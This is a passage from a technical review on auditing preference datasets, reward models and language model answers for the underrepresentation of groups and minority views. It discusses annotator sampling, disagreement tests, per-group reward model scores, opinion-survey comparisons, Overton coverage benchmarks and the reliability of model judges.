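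This screening does not prevent a fall in the total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which artificial agents, not language models, gather apples in simulated environments, and the researchers choose training settings by either total harvest or Nash welfare. In one environment, choosing by Nash welfare reduced the harvest only from 1,405 apples to 1,353, and the agents shared it far more evenly. In another, the chosen settings made the agents equal by reducing their production to the level of a standard training algorithm. An outcome that is worse for every agent cannot score higher on Nash welfare, but an outcome with a much smaller total can, if the division is more even. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a more even division came with a small loss or a large one.

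Measuring equality between groups is still useful, since a large gap shows a developer where to look, but the measure should be reported alongside the groups' scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports a fairness index of about 0.99, an average group score of 0.90 to 0.95 and a minimum of 0.89 to 0.94. Together, these figures show that the groups have similar scores near the top of the scale. The index alone could not show this, because it would be just as high if all the groups scored near the bottom.

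## Finding underrepresentation in preference data and reward models

After choosing a population, its groups and a fairness criterion, a developer can check how far the existing preference data and reward model fall short. A natural order is to compare the annotators with the reference population, check what the dataset recorded about them, test whether their disagreements correlate with group membership, and then score the reward model separately for each group. These checks cannot detect a view that none of the candidate responses expressed.

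### Comparing the annotators with the population

Checking whether a group is underrepresented requires both its share of the annotators and its share of the preference comparisons, which sets its weight in the pooled reward. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and 10% of the annotators, but supplies only 5% of the comparisons because its members work fewer hours. The group then has a quarter of the influence that its size would justify.

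Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, liken building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and recommend survey methods such as setting recruitment quotas and weighting the sample afterwards. In this example, each of the group's comparisons would get a weight of 4 and every other comparison a weight of 0.84. Weighting makes estimates less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted comparisons estimate an average about as well as 680 unweighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the people who took part are typical of their group. If two annotators supplied all 50 comparisons, their personal quirks would count four times as much.

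### What the dataset recorded

Audits often stop at this point because records are missing. The best count of these gaps comes from the neighboring field of hate speech detection. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 78 of them (58%) report no annotator demographics. Age and gender are each available for 33 datasets, education for 18, and political leanings for only three. In 48 datasets, the creators settled disagreements by simple majority vote, and in nine they discarded the contested items.

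Documentation of preference data for language models seems to be getting worse. The survey by Xu, Santosh and Plank cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators after 2022. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, gives the example of Anthropic, which described the roughly 20 US-based workers behind its early models but listed no annotator demographics in its documentation of Claude 3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and lists the makeup of those workforces as an open question.

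Individual judgments matter even more than demographics, because an audit is sometimes possible without group labels but is very limited when annotators' votes have been merged. The public preference datasets HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally included only merged labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later released the individual labels with the support of the datasets' creators. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out samples with high disagreement, keeping about 10,000 of 12,000 pairs, so anyone auditing it would have underestimated how much annotators disagreed. At a minimum, a dataset should keep every judgment with a pseudonymous ID for the annotator.

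### Testing whether disagreement follows group lines

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and split 7 to 3, and the three dissenters are exactly the three annotators over 60. If age had nothing to do with the judgment, every set of three people would be equally likely to dissent. Ten people can form 120 sets of three, so the probability of this particular set is 1/120, or about 0.8%.

A single item on which the dissenters are exactly the annotators over 60 proves nothing, because an auditor who looks for such items will find some in any large dataset. Among 1,000 items with similar 7–3 splits, chance alone would produce about eight. A count well above that would be hard to attribute to chance. If the items are independent, 15 or more matches will occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and 25 or more about twice in a million.

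Items are not independent if the same people judge all of them. Three annotators who share a taste for short answers will dissent together repeatedly, and if they all happen to be over 60, this will look like an effect of age. If the same ten annotators judge every item, a random choice of three would pick those same people 1 time in 120. The evidence that age is responsible can therefore never be stronger than 1 in 120, even if the three dissent together on all 1,000 items. To get stronger evidence, the auditor would need more annotators over 60 rather than more items.

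Exact matches are also a crude measure, since they ignore an item on which two of the three older annotators dissent. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses all the judgments. It divides the level of agreement among members of a group by their level of agreement with outsiders. A ratio near 1 means the grouping explains little of the disagreement, while a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

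The result depends on how one measures agreement. If two members of a group agree on 80% of items, and a member and an outsider agree on 60%, the ratio is 1.33. But two people who answered by tossing coins would agree on about half the items. If we instead measure agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, it is 0.6 within the group and 0.2 between members and outsiders, and the ratio is 3. An audit report should therefore name the measure along with the ratio.

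To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep each annotator's judgments together, and recalculate the ratio. They repeat this many times and count how often a random grouping produces a value as extreme as the real one. Keeping each person's judgments together accounts for the same individuals dissenting repeatedly. An auditor who tests many groups will still get false alarms. At a 5% threshold, testing 40 irrelevant groups will flag two on average, so the paper also reports results after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

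The test found groups whose judgments differed significantly in two datasets, one of chatbot conversations rated for safety and one of social media posts rated for offensiveness. But checking one attribute at a time may not be enough. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which safety ratings hardly differed by ethnicity or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two.

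### Separating disagreement from noise

Disagreements that don't follow group lines may come from mistakes or from sincere differences between individuals. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly. They read samples of these pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Errors in the answers contributed to the conflict in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while length contributed in 38% and 44%. Most of the conflict was therefore sincere, though much of it concerned length and formatting and had little to do with moral or political values.

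Reward models trained in the usual way do not detect this conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict merged helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie. The model thus scored sharply divided pairs more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

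Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a more basic doubt about whether annotators agree with themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored by people in many countries, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No method of aggregation can recover a preference from such ratings, and an algorithm that looks for minority views could easily mistake them for a minority view.

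The natural way to check whether dissent is just noise is to show annotators some items twice. Someone who dissents both times has a stable, unusual view, while someone who switches sides has given little information. Repeats don't reveal differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. One may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and finding this difference requires asking them what they meant.

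Removing inconsistent annotators may remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. In a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, developers who screen for consistency should check how the verdicts change.

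*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates noise and group disagreement together. Older statistical methods assume that each item has one correct label and infer that label and each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per item for each group. In its model, an annotator either gives their group's label or, with a probability that varies by person, ignores the item and answers according to a personal habit.

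If each annotator of the 7–3 item pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of two labels at random, each gives the intended label 90% of the time, and each vote multiplies the odds for its label by 9. Under the assumption of a single correct label, the majority's four-vote lead gives odds of 9 to the fourth power, or 6,561 to 1, in its favor, and the three dissenters look unreliable. NUTMEG estimates a label for the three older annotators separately. Their three votes give odds of 9 cubed, or 729 to 1, that their group's label is the dissenting one, so their dissent doesn't lower their reliability ratings.

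Those odds would be just as high if the three dissenters had nothing in common except the group label. NUTMEG takes the groups as given, so the shuffling test should come first. In simulations, NUTMEG overestimated group disagreement when there was very little.

Those simulations used 150 artificial annotators, a fifth of them in the minority, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a leading single-label method. Smaller minorities required far more data. When the minority was 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time. When it was 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough, largely because random assignment leaves many items without any minority annotator. With five labels per item, the chance of this is 59% for each item.

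On real data, the benefit depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how each group would rate the politeness of emails, and cleaning the labels with NUTMEG before training made the predictions more accurate. Cleaning made no significant difference when the models predicted ratings of how offensive online comments were. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups did not systematically disagree about the comments.

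*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) leaves the labels as they are and predicts each annotator's rating. Its model, DEM-MoE, combines the text with what it has learned about the annotator and the annotator's demographics, and sends the result to two or three of several specialized subnetworks. It had the lowest error for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, where demographics predict ratings fairly well. A simpler language model did better on the safety ratings, which demographics hardly predict. A model like DEM-MoE helps only after an audit has found a group pattern for it to learn.

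### The ecological fallacy

Inferring a person's view from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of older annotators and 40% of younger ones prefer short answers. With 100 people in each group, the sampling error of that 20-point gap is about 7 points, so an audit would probably detect it. But assuming that an older annotator prefers short answers would still be wrong 40% of the time.

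Real demographic labels can be even weaker. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person. Adding components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and randomly shuffled groups worked as well as the real ones. Since the model was already trained on each person's earlier judgments, the result shows only that demographics added nothing beyond those judgments.

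In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the harder test of predicting ratings by people the model had never seen. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict individual ratings. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, and adding an identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics added almost nothing. The gain for known annotators had come mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually.

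DEM-MoE does not overturn this finding. In four of its five datasets, between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, so its success was mostly with annotators whose other ratings it had trained on.

There are exceptions, especially when the text is about the group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite work in which LGBTQ annotators rated homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators did. Their own data covered toxicity in general and included only annotators in the United States. Average differences like these are a good reason to compare how well a model serves each group, but they don't justify filling in missing judgments by asking what a typical member would say.

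### Scoring the reward model for each group

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reward models on the preferences of more than 1,500 PRISM participants, who had each scored several answers to their own prompts. The researchers split these scores into pairs and calculated each group's agreement rate, which is the share of its pairs where the reward model put the two answers in the same order as the participant. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. They calculated it for nine attributes, seven of which appear here.

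| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

*Gaps in agreement across the nine reward models, in percentage points. "Significant" means a p-value below 0.05.*

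The gaps for religion are the largest, but sampling noise inflates the measure when an attribute has many small groups. With 200 pairs per group and a true agreement rate of 65% in every group, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points across ten groups and about 4 across two. The gaps for English proficiency, for example, are large but mostly not significant. The chi-squared test used for significance probably gives p-values that are too small, because it treats every pair as independent even though each participant supplied many. A permutation test that shuffles profiles among participants would be safer. The findings for ethnicity and location are the most convincing, because they recur in nearly every model with very small p-values.

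Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o and similar models answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these averages imply that a non-religious answer would beat a Buddhist one about 71% of the time. But language models wrote all of these answers, so the low scores may partly reflect caricatures of the groups. The agreement rates are better evidence because they come from real people's choices.

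*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven older open reward models with opinion surveys, a method researchers more often apply to language models. Each reward model scores every possible answer to a survey question, and a formula turns the scores into percentages, just as Bradley-Terry turns two rewards into a probability. Elle then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close these percentages were to each demographic group's answers.

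Overall alignment with PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. The models were more consistent in how they ranked the groups, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings on 493 questions from American surveys. On these questions, the models aligned most closely with people from the South and people with less formal education. Instructing a reward model to answer as a member of a given group barely changed the results.

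The overall figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 become probabilities of 73% and 27%, which is close to a group that splits 70–30. Multiplying both rewards by five gives 99% and 1%, although the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order. A model with small rewards can therefore look representative just because its probabilities are close to even. This affects the ranking of groups within one model less, but it still matters because near-even probabilities are also closer to the answers of evenly divided groups.

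### A proposed repair

Li and colleagues also propose a method called FaRM, which continues training the reward model on pairs of answers written for different groups. It chooses pairs that the original model scored very differently, and minimizes

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two rewards)² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)²

averaged over the pairs. The first term pushes the two rewards together. The second keeps the model close to its original form, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

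The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in a small Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in a Llama one. But the Llama model became considerably worse at general reward modeling, with its average score on four tests falling from 90.9 to 82.3. The researchers tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

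FaRM also illustrates the levelling-down objection. With λ at zero, a reward model that gives every answer the same score satisfies the objective perfectly but is useful to no one. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and fell slightly for some it had served well. That trade is defensible if the improvement is large enough.

### When group labels are missing or sensitive

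Developers without group labels should not guess them from names or writing style. Such guesses put some people in the wrong group, and they classify people without their consent. It is often more useful to ask annotators directly about the relevant attitude, such as how much detail they like in an answer. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues mention a study in which attitudes related to the task predicted ratings better than demographics did.

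Demographic profiles can identify people even without names. The toxicity dataset that Xu, Derricks and colleagues used has 17,172 annotators and 2,535 combinations of attributes, or about seven people per combination on average, and many combinations must have only one. Developers can reduce the risk by making demographic questions optional, using broad categories, storing the answers separately from the judgments, and publishing no figures for very small groups. The last precaution hides the groups that an audit is meant to find, so an auditor bound by confidentiality should still see their figures.

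If the dataset has annotator IDs but no demographics, an auditor can use repeated items to find annotators who consistently disagree with the majority, or group annotators by their choices and test the groups on new items.

If a dataset has several judgments per item but no annotator IDs, a reward model can still learn where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on every individual judgment to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. It was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. A developer can use it to find prompts to investigate, but not to learn who disagrees or why.

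Some checks need only the reward model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and scored the same answer under both versions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, systematically gave higher scores under the white and male versions. This difference would cancel out in training if it were the same for every answer to a prompt. But the model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which would train a language model to treat users differently by race or gender. The test can detect unequal treatment of the people mentioned in prompts, but it cannot show whether the reward model's scores match their preferences.

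## Measuring whose views a model's answers express

A reward model that treats every group fairly can still produce a language model that gives only the majority's answer, because tuning magnifies small differences in reward. An audit therefore has to examine the language model's answers as well as the reward model. The oldest method is to give the language model an opinion survey and compare its choices with the public's. Newer tests let the model answer in its own words, which is closer to ordinary use but harder to score.

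### Comparing a model with an opinion survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set the pattern for the survey method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers showed a language model each question with the options labeled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. They set refusals aside, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add to 100%, and compared the resulting distribution with each group's.

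Survey options usually have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should cost less than an answer at the opposite end. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option counts as 1. For a question with N options,

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the model's overall score is the average over questions.

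Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a group choose the first, second, third and fourth of four ordered options, and the model always picks the fourth. To match the group, 30% of the model's probability has to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, even though the model never gives the answers that 60% of the group chose.

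| Model's behavior | Distance | Score | Share of the group whose answer never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the fourth option | 1.0 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Always picks the third option | 0.8 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Picks all four equally often | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0% |
| Matches the group | 0 | 1 | 0% |

*Scores against a group that splits 10, 20, 30 and 40%.*

A model that always picks the third option scores better than one that always picks the group's favorite, because the third option is closer on average to the group's answers. A model that picks at random scores better than both. A model can also score high while leaving out a small minority. If 90% of a population chooses the last option and 10% the first, a model that always picks the last scores 0.90.

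The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, ignores the order of the options. When a model always gives the same answer, this distance equals the share of people who chose a different answer, which is 0.6 in the first example. It is worth reporting alongside the Wasserstein score. For minority views, the most direct check is to list every option that at least 5% of people chose but the model almost never chooses.

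### What the surveys have found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall US public than any of the models was. Tuning on human feedback often made models less representative. OpenAI's untuned model davinci scored 0.80 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.78 for those with $100,000 or more, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.69 and 0.71. The score fell more for the poorer group, leaving it less well represented than the richer one. The tuned OpenAI models were closest to liberal and well-educated people.

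Much of the fall seems to come from sharpening, the concentration of probability on a single answer. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers on contentious topics resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

All nine models reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The researchers point to the lack of older people among InstructGPT's contractors, but the untuned models had the same weakness, so the choice of annotators cannot fully explain it.

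Recent models show a similar pattern by class and religion. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most common answer, and measured how close it was to each person's. Agreement was higher for people with more education, more money and white-collar jobs, and lower for religious people. Muslims had the lowest agreement score of any social group, 0.051 below Protestants. By the paper's formula, that equals one extra step of disagreement on a four-option scale in one question out of five. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. The effect of age depended on the model.

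Some of these gaps probably come from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. Others may come from the scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest overall scores, both tend to choose the middle of the scale, a safe choice under any measure of average distance.

The study also found that country and 15 personal characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in how well a model agreed with an individual. Most of the variation was between people whom these categories do not distinguish.

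Companies rarely release the untuned versions of their best models, which makes it harder to test whether tuning still narrows a model's range of opinions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the untuned and tuned versions of three open models. The models answered 59 Pew questions about economics in free text, as if they were survey participants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The average total variation distance from the public's answers was 0.25 to 0.27 for the untuned versions and 0.37 to 0.46 for the tuned ones. The untuned versions were hardly better than an even split between the options, which scored 0.27. The tuned versions also reused the same pairs of words 8 to 14 times as much as the untuned ones.

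The result reversed when the researchers asked the models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Two of the three tuned versions did better than their untuned counterparts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average distance of 0.14. So a tuned model can have fairly accurate information about public opinion and still write as if nearly everyone agreed. Asking a model how many people hold a view tests that information but tells an auditor little about what the model's users will read.

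### Sampling many open-ended answers

The simplest open-ended test is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 real requests with no single right answer. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

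Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. More random sampling helped only a little. With settings designed for variety, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. A user who switches to another company's model may therefore still not find the missing view.

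Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar 50 people's answers to the same request would be, so these figures have no human baseline. Embeddings also reflect subject matter, so an essay for car-free streets and an essay against them may count as close. A high similarity score is a reason to read the answers and sort them by position, but it does not show that a view is missing.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that answers seem less varied after tuning largely because tuning removes poor answers and produces longer ones that combine several views. If every answer gives both sides of an argument, the answers will look alike even though no view has disappeared. An auditor should therefore count the views within each answer as well as across answers.

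Detecting a rare view also requires sampling many answers. If a model expresses a view in 5% of its answers, a sample of 20 answers has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance. When a view does not appear in n answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Fifty answers without the view therefore rule out only rates above about 6%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

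*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) avoided having to sort free text by using dilemmas with two possible actions. For each of 2,262 situations, such as whether to confront someone or stay quiet, ten people chose an action, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times in their own words, with instructions to commit to one action. Where the people split evenly, an average model still recommended the same action more than 91% of the time. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten different models, at least 83% agreed on average. The majority in ten independent coin tosses would average 62%, so the models agreed far more than they would by chance.

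The researchers are concerned that one model may advise millions of people and push all of them the same way. They do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's opinions. They also found that even frontier models contradicted the human consensus in 15% to 20% of the dilemmas where that consensus was strong, so measuring variety alone is not enough.

### Measuring Overton coverage

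A test of Overton pluralism needs a list of the reasonable views. OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, gets the list from people. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the census on age, sex, ethnicity and political party. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented that opinion, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if its holders give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and

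coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

Participants expressed six viewpoints on a question about gun control. Suppose an answer represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position. Its coverage, the share of viewpoints it represents, is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it gives 0.66. The unweighted score is better for detecting missing minority views because each missing viewpoint lowers it equally, however few people hold that view.

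The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints. Taking the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would have raised coverage to 69%, so no model covered the other 31%. The average weighted score was 0.48, lower than the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is because large groups give more varied ratings, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

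Small groups have the opposite problem, because one person's rating could decide whether the model covered a viewpoint. With three questions per person, each question had about 60 participants, so only three people represented a viewpoint with 5% support. Averaging the ratings also affects the result. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 pass while ratings of 4, 4 and 3 fail, although two out of three people felt represented in both cases.

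A model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also reporting validity, the share of the stated views that people actually hold, and removing paraphrases before counting. For example, suppose an answer states ten positions. Two repeat others, three have no real supporters, and the other five each match a different one of the population's six viewpoints. With the repeats removed, the answer's coverage is 5/6, or 83%, but its validity is 5/8, or 63%.

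PluralEval, the benchmark in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, takes its views from public discussions instead of a survey. It breaks people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer contains. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which a test with only neutral prompts would have missed. This supports Vishwarupe and colleagues' objection that a model can look pluralistic overall while agreeing with each user.

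The results also depend on what is counted. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written book reviews with human ones. The best setup, Gemini 2.5 writing as a range of personas, mentioned 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage of perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics and opinions that made up a whole review, was considerably lower for every model. Counting only topics would therefore have missed most of the loss. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses, which avoids defining categories in advance.

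A related measure is the range of political positions a model will express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, gave 28 models writing tasks designed to draw out political positions and recorded which ones each model expressed, stayed neutral on or refused. DeepSeek's models had the narrowest range and Google's Gemini models the widest. This measure helps distinguish views a model leaves out by default from those it will not write even on request.

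### Testing for one missing perspective

If a developer already suspects which view is missing, testing for it directly takes less work than compiling a full list of viewpoints. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty et al., 2026) tested whether models mention religion when people ask for advice about grief, marriage or guilt. Any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader counted, yet only about 8% of answers across 27 models and 150 questions included one. In a separate survey, 1,125 Americans read such questions and said whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Their average response was close to "maybe", and even non-religious respondents saw some relevance.

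The 8% figure overstates the general problem. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. They also asked people about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may bring up religion more freely than a chatbot should. And some questions don't call for a range of views. Wingate and colleagues criticize a model for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not mentioning creation stories, but that question has an established answer.

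*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, *The Washington Post*, June 2026) describes a simpler test of political balance. Schaul gave several models more than two dozen political questions and marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

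The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that this is not how people use Claude, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. But the limit applied to every model, and Gemini still included both sides. A left-right score is also not a test for minority views. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support, so the missing view was the majority's. An answer that gives one Democratic and one Republican argument can still leave out other views.

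### Question format and wording

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but they may not predict what a model says in conversation. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave models statements from psychological questionnaires and dilemmas based on those statements. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions in the dilemmas. Santurkar and colleagues had already left open whether their results would carry over to free text. Developers whose users write open-ended prompts should test with them and treat survey scores as a quick first check.

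Refusals can distort either format. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time, and the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Dropping them makes the models comparable but removes some of the questions on which minorities are most likely to disagree, so studies should report refusal rates separately.

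*Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes to a question shifted models' opinions considerably. Suppose a model picks "agree" 80% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. Testing only one order would be badly misleading, while testing both gives an average of 60% and reveals a 40-point order effect. The same approach works for wording. Researchers can write several versions of each question, give all of them to every model, and report how much the results vary.

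### Using a model as the judge

Human ratings are expensive, so most open-ended tests use a language model to judge which view an answer contains. How often people agree with the judge depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions between two clearly opposed actions and agreed with all of them. Grief-Albert and colleagues' judge had to sort free text into four ordered options, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If all four options were equally common, the judge and the expert would disagree on about one answer in four.

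Even a low error rate can swamp a rare view. Suppose a judge recognizes a minority view in 90% of the answers that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the view is truly in 5% of answers, the judge will report 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%. If the view vanishes completely, the judge will still report 5%. When people have checked enough answers to estimate both error rates, the true rate is

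(reported rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

which here gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%.

A judge may also apply a rule differently from the people who wrote it. In one example from Wingate and colleagues, an answer suggests talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and their judge scored it as containing no religion. The rubric leaves it unclear whether a spiritual advisor counts as a religious leader.

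OvertonBench includes an automated version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how well each participant would feel represented. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Predicting each rating from the participant's average rating of the other seven answers gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini added little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and automated scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, which keeps most of the ranking intact. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores instead lowers the correlation to about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Developers should not choose between models on the automated score alone.

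Judges are probably weakest on contested questions, which are the ones that matter here. Jiang and colleagues obtained 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that scores from judges and reward models correlated less well with the average rating when people disagreed. Part of the drop is probably statistical, because contested answers have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and correlations shrink when the range narrows. Either way, researchers should validate the judge on contested answers, with raters from the minority in question.

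### How many prompts a test needs

Researchers often compare two models by win rate, the share of prompts on which one model gives the better answer. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, the margin is 14 percentage points, so a 60% win rate is compatible with no improvement. A margin of 7 points requires about 200 prompts, and a margin of 3 points requires about 1,000.

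Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps much less. If half the variation in results comes from the prompts themselves, 20 answers to each of 50 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent results, not 1,000, and the margin of error is 10 points. Extra samples help even less when a model repeats itself. Poole-Dayan and colleagues correctly account for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate their margins of error.

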